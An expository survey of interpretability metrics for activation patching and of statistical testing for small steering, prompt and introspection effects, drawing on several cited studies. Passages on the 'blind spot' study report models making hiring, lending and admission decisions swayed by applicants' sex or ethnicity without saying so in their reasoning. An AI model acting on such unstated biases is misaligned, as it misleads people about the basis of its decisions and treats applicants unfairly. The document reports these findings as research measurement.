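When the subject is replaced with a similar one, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only about a fifth more important by logit difference. With random noise, the two scores rank the tokens differently. Zhang and Nanda found that the last token also looked more important by probability than by logit difference when they patched other numbers of layers, and they confirmed that the choice of score affects results in a model with six billion parameters.

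The likely reason is that probability exaggerates the difference between large and small effects when the correct answer starts out improbable. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01, one patch raises its log-odds by 1 nat, and another raises them by 3. The second effect is three times as large as the first in log-odds, but more than nine times as large in probability, where the gains are 0.017 and 0.159.

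These results weaken the case for the last subject token without refuting it. The choice of corruption matters about as much as the choice of score. When Zhang and Nanda patched only the last subject token, corrupting the subject with random noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak from replacing it with a similar subject. Patching several layers together also produced peaks typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately.

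### Heads that work against the correct answer

Some parts of a model make the correct answer less probable. In GPT-2 small, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the choice between "Mary" and "John" to a group of attention heads, called a circuit. Two of these heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer and position), make the model less likely to choose the correct name.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching would find these heads again. They averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads. When they swapped the second name, patching detected both opposing heads if they measured the effect by logit difference, but missed head 11.10 if they measured it by probability.

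Probability can miss heads that make the correct name less likely because it can't fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the correct name from the clean prompt had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. The threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027, which required a head to make the name about ten times less probable. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, nearly three quarters of its value, and wasn't detected. Logit difference has no such lower limit. With random noise, the average probability in the corrupted run was 0.13, which left more room for a drop, and probability detected both heads.

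Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names in the sentence with unrelated ones, which reduced the probability of the original name to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, but logit difference could still detect them. The same problem can arise when patching in the other direction. If the clean run already gives the correct name a probability close to 1, disabling an opposing head can hardly raise it.

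A better score does not make up for a poorly chosen corruption. The circuit also contains three "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the subject, they found at most one of the three with either probability or logit difference. When they corrupted the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every combination of score and corruption. Random noise also made one early head appear to hurt the model, although Wang and colleagues had shown that it helps. Logit difference reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

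### Which scores to use, and when

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers who are still exploring, and don't yet know which parts of the model matter, to compute several scores. This takes little computation compared with running the model, and a result is more convincing when all the scores agree. When the scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most.

Their main argument for logit difference is that it matches how the model works. Each component adds something to the residual stream, and logit difference is a mostly linear function of the residual stream's final value. A head that always adds 1 to the difference therefore gets a score of 1, whatever the other components do. By contrast, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit difference is also unaffected by a component that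 raises the logits of all names equally.

Heimersheim and Nanda patched successive layers of GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", and the scores diverged. The rank of the correct answer changed sharply near layer 15 and barely changed at other layers. Around layer 17, the logit difference rose modestly while the probability rose steeply, and after that layer the log-probability stopped rising. Someone using only rank or only probability would probably have identified one or two decisive layers, although many contributed.

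Continuous scores also help because models can partly compensate for disabled components. When researchers disable one of the name mover heads, a backup head takes over some of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 1 nat to the logit difference lowers it by only 0.3 nats, a change that is still visible in the logit difference but usually not in accuracy.

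Accuracy is more suitable for confirming whether a complete proposed circuit is enough to get the answers right. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the KL divergence for experiments that concern the model's whole output. It also helps when a proposed circuit leaves out opposing heads. Such a circuit can restore more than 100% of the logit difference and look better than the full model, whereas the KL divergence counts deviations in both directions. However, the KL divergence also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

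### The case against logit difference

The logit difference compares only two tokens, so a patch can raise it by making the wrong answer less probable without helping the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular danger in activation patching. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so almost any damage that makes the model's predictions more uniform will lower that probability.

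Suppose the head in the first table is head A, and patching another head, B, just disrupts the model's predictions, leaving "Mary" with a probability of 0.01, "John" with 0.02, and the remaining 0.97 spread over other words. The next table gives the normalised effect of each patch, treating all other words as one group for the KL divergence.

| Score | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.25 | 0.38 |
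| Probability of "Mary" | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | 0.40 | −0.37 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0.46 | −0.24 |

Head B is the more important of the two by logit difference, but every other score shows that the patch moved the model further from the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately. That check reveals the problem in this example, where the log-probability of "Mary" fell by 1.1 nats and that of "John" fell by 3.4.

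### Large effects that change few answers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, measured the same patches with a continuous score and with a count of changed answers. They used GPT-2 small and sentences with two names, and they patched between versions that differed only in the order in which the names first appear. The aim was to make the model give the wrong name. For each prompt, they calculated the fractional decrease in logit difference:

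fractional decrease = 1 − (logit difference after patching / logit difference before)

A value of 0% means no change, and 100% means the two names are equally probable. Before patching, the logit difference averaged about 3.5 nats, so the correct name was roughly 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

Some of their patches replaced a component's whole activation, and others changed it only along a single direction. All the patches below are in layer 8.

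| What the patch replaced | Fractional decrease in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inactive part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by optimisation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
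| One direction in the residual stream, found from attention scores | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The second row shows why Makelov and colleagues prefer the continuous score. The patch removed nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name, yet it changed only about one answer in 24. Several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component that can't change the answer on its own may still matter. If effects of this size added up, three would reverse the preference.

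That row is also the paper's main example of a misleading result. Replacing the whole MLP activation did not weaken the preference, so it would be odd if one direction within it normally carried the information. Makelov and colleagues explain the result with a tiny network that has three internal units and returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no influence on the output, while the second could influence the output but is always zero.

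Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in values from a run with input 3, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. This direction seems to be where the network stores its input, but the network actually uses the third unit. The variation in the first unit activated the second, which plays no part in normal operation.

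The MLP direction in GPT-2 worked in much the same way. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part that cannot affect the output, the decrease in logit difference shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%, although removing an irrelevant part should have made no difference. The logit difference measured the patch's effect correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude from that effect that the model normally uses this direction, and no choice of score can prevent that mistake.

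In the last row of the table, the average fractional decrease in logit difference was 111.5%, but the patch changed only 45.1% of answers. Makelov and colleagues interpret values above 100% as a sign that the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not, but a minority of prompts with very large decreases can also push the average above 100%. Suppose two prompts start with logit differences of 3.5 and 0.1, and a patch lowers both by 1.75. The fractional decreases are 50% and 1,750%, which average 900%. Dividing the average decrease by the average starting difference gives 97%, which describes the result much better.

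### Keeping the rival fixed in medical models

More recent work also relies on logit difference. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, looked for individual neurons that medical language models depend on. They studied four general models and six versions with further medical training. They defined a neuron as one column of the weights through which an MLP writes to the residual stream. To test a neuron, they set every weight in its column to the column's average size but kept the signs. This removes the differences in size between the weights but leaves the neuron in place. They then recorded how much the margin between the correct option and the strongest wrong option fell.

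They identify the strongest wrong option once, in the unmodified model, and keep it fixed so that each question compares the same two options before and after the change. Fixing it also avoids a problem in the first stage of the search. One of the models has 663,552 such columns, so this stage estimates their effects from the slope of the margin, which would be undefined at points where the strongest wrong option switched.

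A margin over a fixed rival misses gains by other wrong options, as in the earlier example with "osmium", so it can understate harm and overstate improvement.

The fixed rival could have exaggerated the study's most surprising result, because that result was an increase in the margin. Shreyas and colleagues selected neurons that supported correct answers on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and then tested them on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. In the two models whose medical training consisted only of imitating example answers, disrupting these neurons raised the PubMedQA margin by averages of 0.018 and 0.026. Any exaggeration is probably small, because such tiny shifts rarely change which wrong option is strongest. Rounding may be a greater concern, because the models ran in a 16-bit format. If the final logits used it too, a single margin could change only in steps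 several times larger than these averages.

When Shreyas and colleagues replaced the activations of all selected neurons with their averages, PubMedQA accuracy fell by 0.4 points in one model and 3.3 in the other. Accuracy should have risen if the neurons were harmful, so this test did not confirm that they are. It is not equivalent to the margin test, which used a different intervention and covered only questions the model had answered correctly. Shreyas and colleagues therefore claim an effect on the margin but not on accuracy.

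Another of their experiments shows more clearly what the margin adds. They disrupted the 1, 8 or 32 most important neurons together in each of the six medically trained models.

| Neurons disrupted | Fall in margin, range over six models | Change in accuracy, range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 to 0.76 | −3.0 to +1.3 points |
| 8 | 0.21 to 1.68 | −4.0 to −1.0 points |
| 32 | 0.53 to 3.20 | −8.7 to −5.7 points |

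With a single neuron, the margin fell in every model, while accuracy fell in three, rose in two and stayed the same in one. With 32 neurons, both fell in every model. The consistent falls in margin are unsurprising because the neurons had already passed a test for lowering it. However, the accuracy losses with 32 neurons suggest that the small single-neuron effects were real. This fits the advice to explore with a continuous score and confirm with accuracy. The study does not test the preference for logit difference, since it ranks neurons by only one score.

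### KL divergence and the replacement of whole layers

Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, use "patching" to mean replacing weights instead of activations. They start with a small model trained to imitate a larger one and replace its layers one by one with the corresponding layers of the large model, which produces models of intermediate size without further training. The order of replacement strongly affects how well these models perform, so the researchers face a similar problem of scoring many small changes.

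Their method tries replacing each remaining layer and keeps the replacement that brings the model's predictions closest to the large model's, measured by KL divergence on 64 texts. They prefer KL divergence to accuracy because it doesn't depend on a particular task and uses the whole distribution of predictions. Perplexity also needs no task, but it measures how well a model predicts a given text, not how closely it follows the large model. If the large model had written the text, average KL divergence and log-perplexity would give the same order.

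Across all the intermediate versions of two small models, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, KL divergence and perplexity had correlations of 0.98 and 0.96. The two measures can still favor different orders. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested all 720 possible orders for replacing DistilGPT2's layers. The order with the lowest total KL divergence did at least as well on perplexity as about 96% of them, but replacing the layers from last to first did slightly better.

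Taking logarithms can also change which order looks best. In an example from Kangaslahti and colleagues, one order produces log-perplexities of 0, 0, 6 and 0, and another produces 0, 3.1, 3.1 and 0. The first order is slightly better in log-perplexity, with a sum of 6 against 6.2, but the second is far better in ordinary perplexity, with a sum of about 46 against 406. The appropriate scale depends on whether one very bad intermediate model is worse than two mediocre ones.

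For larger models, Kangaslahti and colleagues compared their method with 200 random orders by average accuracy on ten tasks. The method beat all 200 for Qwen3-4B and Pythia-6.9B, and all but one for Qwen3-8B. For the two Qwen models, the last-to-first order had the lowest perplexity but not the highest accuracy, so choosing by perplexity alone would have given lower accuracy. KL divergence worked better than cosine distance, which compares the directions of internal activations and so does not directly measure any effect on the output. The method failed for a Llama model until the researchers made it replace one particular layer first.

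These results support Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use KL divergence when the whole output matters, since the goal in this task is to resemble another model in every respect. They don't test logit difference, because the task has no single correct answer and rival answer to compare. The direct evidence for preferring logit difference to probability still comes mainly from Zhang and Nanda's experiments, in which the largest model had six billion parameters.

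## How are small effects of steering, prompts and other interventions tested and reported?

A researcher testing an intervention has to choose a score, what to compare the intervention with, how many items to use and how large an effect would matter. Three studies from 2026 made these choices very differently. One measured margins on 64 prompts, another measured the probability of a single word, and the third counted yes-or-no decisions in up to 2,500 pairs.

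### Measuring a steering effect against a reference

A steering vector can make a model perform a task that its prompt does not demonstrate. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, asked whether such a vector recreates the internal state that a proper prompt for the task produces. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on changing verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a new word. They also made a shuffled version by attaching the answers to the wrong examples. In every intervention, they started from the shuffled prompt and tried to restore the right answer.

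The score was the margin between the complete right answer and a fixed wrong one, both including the token that ends the text. The gain for each prompt was the margin with the intervention minus the margin without it. As a reference for the size of these gains, the researchers used activation patching, copying the activations from the correct prompt into the last token position at the chosen layer and every later one. With this patch, both models preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts, and the margin rose by an average of 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama.

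The normalised effect is the average gain from an intervention divided by the average gain from the reference. Shih and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by drawing 64 prompts with replacement 2,000 times and recalculating both averages each time.

| Intervention | Qwen (95% interval) | Llama (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 (0.384 to 0.720) | 0.824 (0.596 to 1.084) |
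| Correct activation copied at one layer | 0.014 (0.005 to 0.023) | −0.015 (−0.041 to 0.005) |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 (−0.0003 to 0.016) | 0.017 (−0.002 to 0.035) |
| Random direction at full strength | 0.175 (0.090 to 0.270) | −0.316 (−0.501 to −0.174) |

"Natural size" is the distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. The full-strength vectors were 77 times the typical distance in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Vectors scaled to natural size had almost no effect, and copying in the model's own activation at that layer also had almost no effect. Steering therefore works here without recreating the model's natural activations at that layer.

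The comparison directions also limit the conclusions one can draw about the vectors. In Qwen, an equally long vector built for a different task had a larger effect (0.665) than the vector for the right task. The effect depended on using the right vector only in Llama. The random direction had a clear effect in both models, but with opposite signs, which shows why one sham vector is not enough.

The design could detect very small shifts. The interval for the one-layer patch in Qwen implies a standard error of about 0.020 nats, so the minimum detectable effect with 80% power was about 0.06 nats. In Llama it was about 0.09 nats. If margins were spread as in the running example, a shift of 0.06 nats would change accuracy by less than one point, which is too small to detect with 64 prompts. The estimate for the full-strength vector was much less precise because the vector's effect varied more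 between prompts. In Qwen, its interval is about 1.5 nats wide.

### Shifts in a probability close to zero

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can detect that someone has altered its activations. They added a steering vector for a concept such as "love" while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the opening of a conversation. They then removed the vector, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The conversation had the same wording with and without the vector. They averaged the results over nine concepts, with ten vectors per concept, each trained from a different random seed.

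| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Change in log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 0.3% | about 0.4 |
| With a document on how models might introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% | about 4.4 |

The last column follows from the rounded percentages. For the first row, rounding alone would allow anything from almost zero to 0.85 nats.

Detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% by sampling would take about 39,000 answers per condition, while detecting the rise from 0.8% to 39.9% would take about a dozen. Reading probabilities directly therefore helps most with the first prompt, where the rise is smaller. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues estimate that it is more efficient than sampling by several orders of magnitude. But removing sampling noise doesn't show how much the effect varies between concepts. The researchers picked the nine concepts by hand, and ten vectors for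 "love" still represent only one concept. Their error bars show the standard deviation of the results instead of the uncertainty in the mean, so a reader can't work out the minimum detectable effect for concepts in general.

To test whether an injected vector simply pushes the model towards "yes" on every question, the researchers asked control questions unrelated to introspection. On factual questions with obvious answers, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because probabilities near 0 or 1 change little even under a large push. For example, a push of 4.4 nats multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80, but if the probability starts at one in 100,000, it rises by less than 0.1 percentage points.

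Questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better control because the probability of "yes" starts near 50%. A push of 4.4 nats would raise it to almost 99%, but the answers to these questions shifted by at most 8 points. Answers to four questions that the model often gets wrong shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. These results are evidence against a uniform push, but injection may still make uncertain answers easier to change. Reporting the controls in log-odds as well would have made them easier to compare.

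### Small biases in yes-or-no decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details that affect a model's decisions but that it does not mention in its reasoning. Another language model suggested possible biases and wrote two versions of each application, for example one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Seven models then decided whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. Each model gave one sampled decision per version, and McNemar's test compared how often the decision changed in each direction.

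The researchers tested 766 to 2,500 pairs per suspected bias and found 52 biases that met their criteria. The differences in acceptance rate averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. Their usual minimum detectable effect was 4 to 5 points, so many of the effects they found were smaller than the design could reliably detect. If the true effect were 3.4 points and decisions differed in 20% of 1,600 pairs, a test at the 0.001 significance level would detect the effect only about 40% of the time, and the statistically significant estimates would average about 4.5 points. If decisions differed in only 10% of pairs, it would detect the effect about 84% of the time.

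Arcuschin and colleagues use strict tests that suppress borderline results, so the number of biases they report can be treated as a lower bound. They say readers should treat their effect sizes as lower bounds for the same reason, but selecting results by significance tends to exaggerate effect sizes.

Their confidence intervals are too wide because they use the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two versions as separate groups, whereas the significance tests are paired. Only 67% of the intervals exclude zero, although every bias was significant at a threshold stricter than the usual 5%. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 points more often when the application named a minority ethnicity. The published interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, but the p-value from the paired test, with 1,490 pairs, implies an interval of about 4.4 to 7.6, half as wide.

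| | Steering | Introspection | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded for each item | Margin between complete answers | Probability of "yes" | One sampled decision |
| Sample | 64 prompts per model | Nine concepts, ten vectors each | 766 to 2,500 pairs |
| Minimum detectable effect | About 0.06 to 0.09 nats for the one-layer patch | Not reported | Usually 4 to 5 points |
| What it could easily miss | Effects at other layers or in other tasks | Differences between concepts | Biases below about 3 points |

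Reading probabilities would probably have added little to the hidden-bias study, because the models reasoned before deciding. Averaging several decisions per version could have reduced the noise, but each decision requires a new reasoning trace. The researchers were also interested in the decisions themselves, whereas the steering study was about what happens inside the model, where a shift too small to change an answer can still be informative.

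### When probabilities and answers disagree

Few studies report a likelihood score and accuracy for the same intervention on the same items. The medical-neuron study in the previous section did, and found that disrupting one neuron lowered the margin in all six models but raised accuracy in two of them. In the introspection study, the helpful document raised the probability of "yes" about fiftyfold, but most sampled answers would still have been "no".

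In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) give an example of a large steering effect that did not show in the model's written answer. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-term thinking and asked whether it would like a new car now or a better one in a year. The model still chose to wait. However, "latter", the word that began this answer, had a probability of 0.39, the same as "immediate". Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most probable words, so its probability was at most 0.004. Steering therefore raised its log probability by at least 4.6 nats, and another random draw could easily have produced the opposite choice.

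They also found that the result depended on the question format. A vector meant to make the model accept correction worked when the prompt offered "Yes, I authorize this change" and "No" as options. Without the options, the model replied that it could not change its tone without authorisation. A multiple-choice margin would therefore have overstated the vector's effect in ordinary conversation.

Pres and colleagues measured such effects without answer options by scoring written continuations that either showed the target behaviour or opposed it. They focused on the prompts where the unmodified model least favoured the behaviour. On the hardest quarter of the prompts, the score fell by 0.02 for short-sighted continuations and by 0.05 for far-sighted ones. The gap moved in the intended direction, but the short-sighted text, which the intervention was meant to promote, became less probable.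 The changes are in rescaled units, not nats. Each behaviour had only 50 prompts, so the hardest quarter contains about a dozen, and without standard errors it is unclear whether a change of 0.02 is more than noise.

Accuracy can also overstate an effect. *Less is Enough* (2026), a study of training data for steering and other tasks, found that its models tended to choose option A whatever it contained. When the researchers swapped the two options and counted an item as correct only if the model got it right in both orders, the gains from steering were smaller, because some of the apparent effect had come from the preference for A. The stricter score has a lower baseline, since independent guesses are right in both orders only 25% of the time, so one should compare gains rather than raw scores.

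An average gain also doesn't show how many items moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports both the average change in logit difference and the share of items for which steering reduces that difference. In the running example this share is 37%, even though the average effect is positive. Someone who plans to use the vector on individual requests needs both numbers.

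### Reporting a result that shows no effect

*Memory Canonicalization* tested whether rewriting an assistant's stored notes more explicitly makes different language models interpret them the same way. Removing ambiguity raised agreement on facts from 0.730 to 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 172 notes, the 95% interval for this difference was −0.014 to 0.033. The increase of 0.009 is well below the minimum detectable effect of 0.033.

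A non-significant effect is always smaller than the minimum detectable effect, because significance requires 1.96 standard errors and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8. Comparing the two therefore adds little information. It is more useful to compare the minimum detectable effect with the smallest effect that would matter. The study had ample power to detect an improvement of 0.10 in agreement, so if that were the smallest improvement worth having, the result would be good evidence against a useful benefit. It would be very weak evidence if an improvement of 0.01 were enough to matter.

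Equivalence testing makes this comparison formal. The researcher chooses a tolerance before the experiment and starts from the hypothesis that the true effect lies outside it. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, usually at the 5% level, to see whether the data rule out effects above the upper limit and effects below the lower limit. If the data rule out both, the researcher can claim that the effect is practically zero. With each test at 5%, this happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance.

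For the one-layer patch in Qwen, for example, multiplying the normalised effect by the reference gain gives 0.062 nats, with a standard error of 0.020. Suppose the researchers had decided beforehand to ignore effects between −0.10 and +0.10 nats (in fact they set no such limits).

- Against the upper limit, the estimate lies (0.10 − 0.062) / 0.020, or 1.9 standard errors, below +0.10.
- Against the lower limit, it lies (0.062 + 0.10) / 0.020, or 8.1 standard errors, above −0.10.

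Both figures exceed the required 1.64, and the 90% interval of 0.028 to 0.095 is within the tolerance. The patch would therefore count as practically equivalent to doing nothing, even though its effect is significantly greater than zero. These results are compatible because a precise experiment can show both that an effect exists and that it is very small.

A tolerance of 0.05 nats would have changed the conclusion, because the interval extends beyond it. Showing equivalence within 0.05 nats with 80% power would take about 90 prompts if the true effect were zero, and about 400 if it were 0.03 nats, because that is closer to the limit. These figures assume that the effect varies between prompts as much as it did in the experiment.

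The 90% interval for the memory study is about −0.011 to 0.029. This would have supported a claim of equivalence if the tolerance had been set at 0.03 beforehand, but would have been inconclusive with a tolerance of 0.02. Choosing 0.03 after seeing the interval would not support the claim.

A claim that an intervention does no harm, called non-inferiority, needs only the lower limit. Raj (2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*) used such limits to find steering settings that change behaviour without damaging general ability. A setting passed if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed above the limit (−1, −3 or −5 percentage points) on each of three benchmarks. On new items, 37.5% of the chosen settings still met both the behaviour and ability criteria at the 1-point limit, 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

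Failing a test at the 1-point margin does not establish that an intervention is harmful, because some of the failures may come from the small size of the benchmarks. Suppose a harmless intervention changes 4% of 1,500 marks, equally in both directions. The standard error is then about 0.5 points, and the lower end of a 95% interval lies about 1 point below the observed change. The intervention would pass each benchmark only half the time, and all three about one time in eight if they were independent.

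A null result is also more convincing if the same experiment can find an effect known to exist. The steering study uses its reference patch for this check. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and their method found 34 of the 40 planted biases, always in the right direction. Planting biases tests the whole procedure, including the step that writes the applications, which a power calculation does not cover.

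### How large does an effect have to be to matter?

Researchers have not agreed on how large a steering effect must be to be meaningful. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts a response as effectively steered if the logit difference changes by at least 0.2 in the intended direction, but acknowledges that the size of a meaningful shift is not well established. The paper defends the threshold by noting that most interventions that shift the logit difference in the intended direction also meet it. That shows how common such shifts are, but not whether they are large enough to matter.

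The effect of a 0.2-nat increase depends on the item. When answers are sampled, an answer that starts at 50% rises to 55%, while one that starts at 1% rises only to 1.2%. With greedy decoding, the effect on accuracy depends on how many items have margins close to zero.

One can estimate this number from the unmodified model before testing any intervention. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 items have margins between −0.5 and +0.5 nats. The density near zero is 6% of items per nat. A uniform shift of 0.1 nats would raise accuracy by 0.06 × 0.1, or 0.6 percentage points, which is six more correct answers. If the smallest improvement worth having is one percentage point, the smallest effect of interest is 0.01 / 0.06, or about 0.17 nats.

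This conversion assumes that items close to zero respond like the others. If the intervention mainly affects items the model is already certain about, a large average gain may change no answers. A researcher can check this by calculating the average shift separately for items near zero, although the estimate will be noisy if there are few of them.

If harmless rewordings of an instruction change the margin by 0.15 nats, a prompt that gains 0.05 nats is unlikely to be worth recommending, however certain the gain is. In a study of mechanisms, it may be more useful to report an effect as a share of a reference effect than as a number of answers. For example, the one-layer patch in Qwen produced 1.4% of the reference effect.

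Whether a small effect matters also depends on the stakes. An effect of 3 points could justify action in lending, but probably would not if it only changed how often a chatbot uses lists. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that 3 points amounts to about 30 decisions per 1,000 applications. This is a net figure, and more individual decisions may change. For Claude Sonnet 4 and ethnicity, the p-value implies that about 150 of the 1,490 pairs received different decisions, roughly 120 in favour of the minority version and 30 against. Some of these differences came from sampling alone, and repeating identical applications would show how many.

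### Choosing among layers, strengths and scores

Most interventions come in many versions. Raj first tried steering at every layer and then tested nine layers at eight nonzero strengths, or 72 settings for each behaviour and model. Even if none of these settings worked, the best one would look promising by chance.

The next table shows how promising results can look when the true average effect is zero, for tests with 71 items each. It is calculated for independent settings and item-by-item shifts with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, as in the running example. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the inflation is smaller in practice.

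| Settings tried | Chance of at least one significant result | Average gain of the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 nats |
| 6 | 26% | 0.045 nats |
| 24 | 71% | 0.07 nats |
| 72 | 98% | 0.085 nats |

If none of the 72 settings had any effect, the best one would still appear to gain 0.085 nats, almost as much as the real effect of 0.1 in the running example. A more sensitive score does not solve this problem, because the table already uses margins.

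One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance limit by the number of tests. The memory study ran six tests, so the limit for each was 0.05 / 6, or 0.0083. Its best result, an improvement in how consistently models interpreted emotions, had a p-value of 0.010, so it failed. It also failed two less strict corrections. The researchers, who had not registered their analysis in advance, reported the result as exploratory.

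For 72 settings, the Bonferroni limit is about 0.0007, and detecting the effect in the running example takes 161 items instead of 71. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the best setting on one set of items and test only that setting on another, where a setting that came first only by chance has an expected gain of zero. With 71 items in each set, this takes 142 in total, and the final test can use the ordinary 5% limit.

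Raj used this second approach, taking the steering vectors from one set of examples, the layer and strength from another, and the final results from a third. A setting that failed the final test could not be replaced. Behavioural gains on the second and third sets had a rank correlation of 0.945, so choosing the best setting had not distorted their order much. Preserved ability was less reliable, as the 37.5% survival rate at the strictest limit shows. But held-out items can't reveal harm the benchmarks don't measure. Raj found that some settings within the limits still damaged other abilities or had uneven effects on free-form text.

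Checking the results repeatedly during an experiment also gives researchers several chances to find an apparent effect. The memory researchers looked at their averages after 14, 19, 33, 43 and 108 notes. In several early checks, removing ambiguity seemed to help with facts more clearly than anything else did. The final analysis did not confirm this, so stopping at one of those checks would have produced a misleading paper.

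Arcuschin and colleagues planned their checks instead. They began with 200 pairs, doubled the number at each stage, and required much stronger evidence early on. With a final p-value threshold of 0.001, a bias tested on half of the available pairs counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.000003. They also dropped biases that were unlikely to reach significance. Together, these rules saved about a third of the computation. They applied a Bonferroni correction for the 30 to 190 biases they typically tested per model.

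The introspection study had fewer safeguards against selection, but it reported all 24 combinations of question wording and background document. The model's ability to identify the injected concept reached 1.66 bits of information in the best combination, compared with 1.05 bits in the combination that produced the 39.9% result. A reader who saw only the first figure would expect too much from a typical prompt. The best prompt for one model may also be a bad one for another. The document that helped Qwen lowered the detection accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%.

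The choice of score gives researchers similar freedom. Log-likelihood, margin and probability usually agree, so trying all three inflates false positives less than trying three unrelated tests. But they can show effects in opposite directions, as with the short-sighted continuations, and researchers can then report whichever result they prefer. Naming one primary score in advance prevents this. The plan should be specific, for example "the mean paired change in margin over the wrong option that the unmodified model ranks highest, at layer 12 and strength 1". The other scores are still useful as secondary results if the report includes all of them.

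Shih and colleagues fixed the task, model, layer, strength, prompts and analysis before looking at the results of their main comparison. They deliberately chose settings where steering worked well, so the results show how two successful cases behave but not how often steering succeeds. For a supplementary test, they set in advance a limit of 0.00001 on the difference in length between two vectors, but rounding in the 16-bit format produced errors about ten times as large. They published the numbers without relaxing the limit or repeating the test, and based no conclusion on them.
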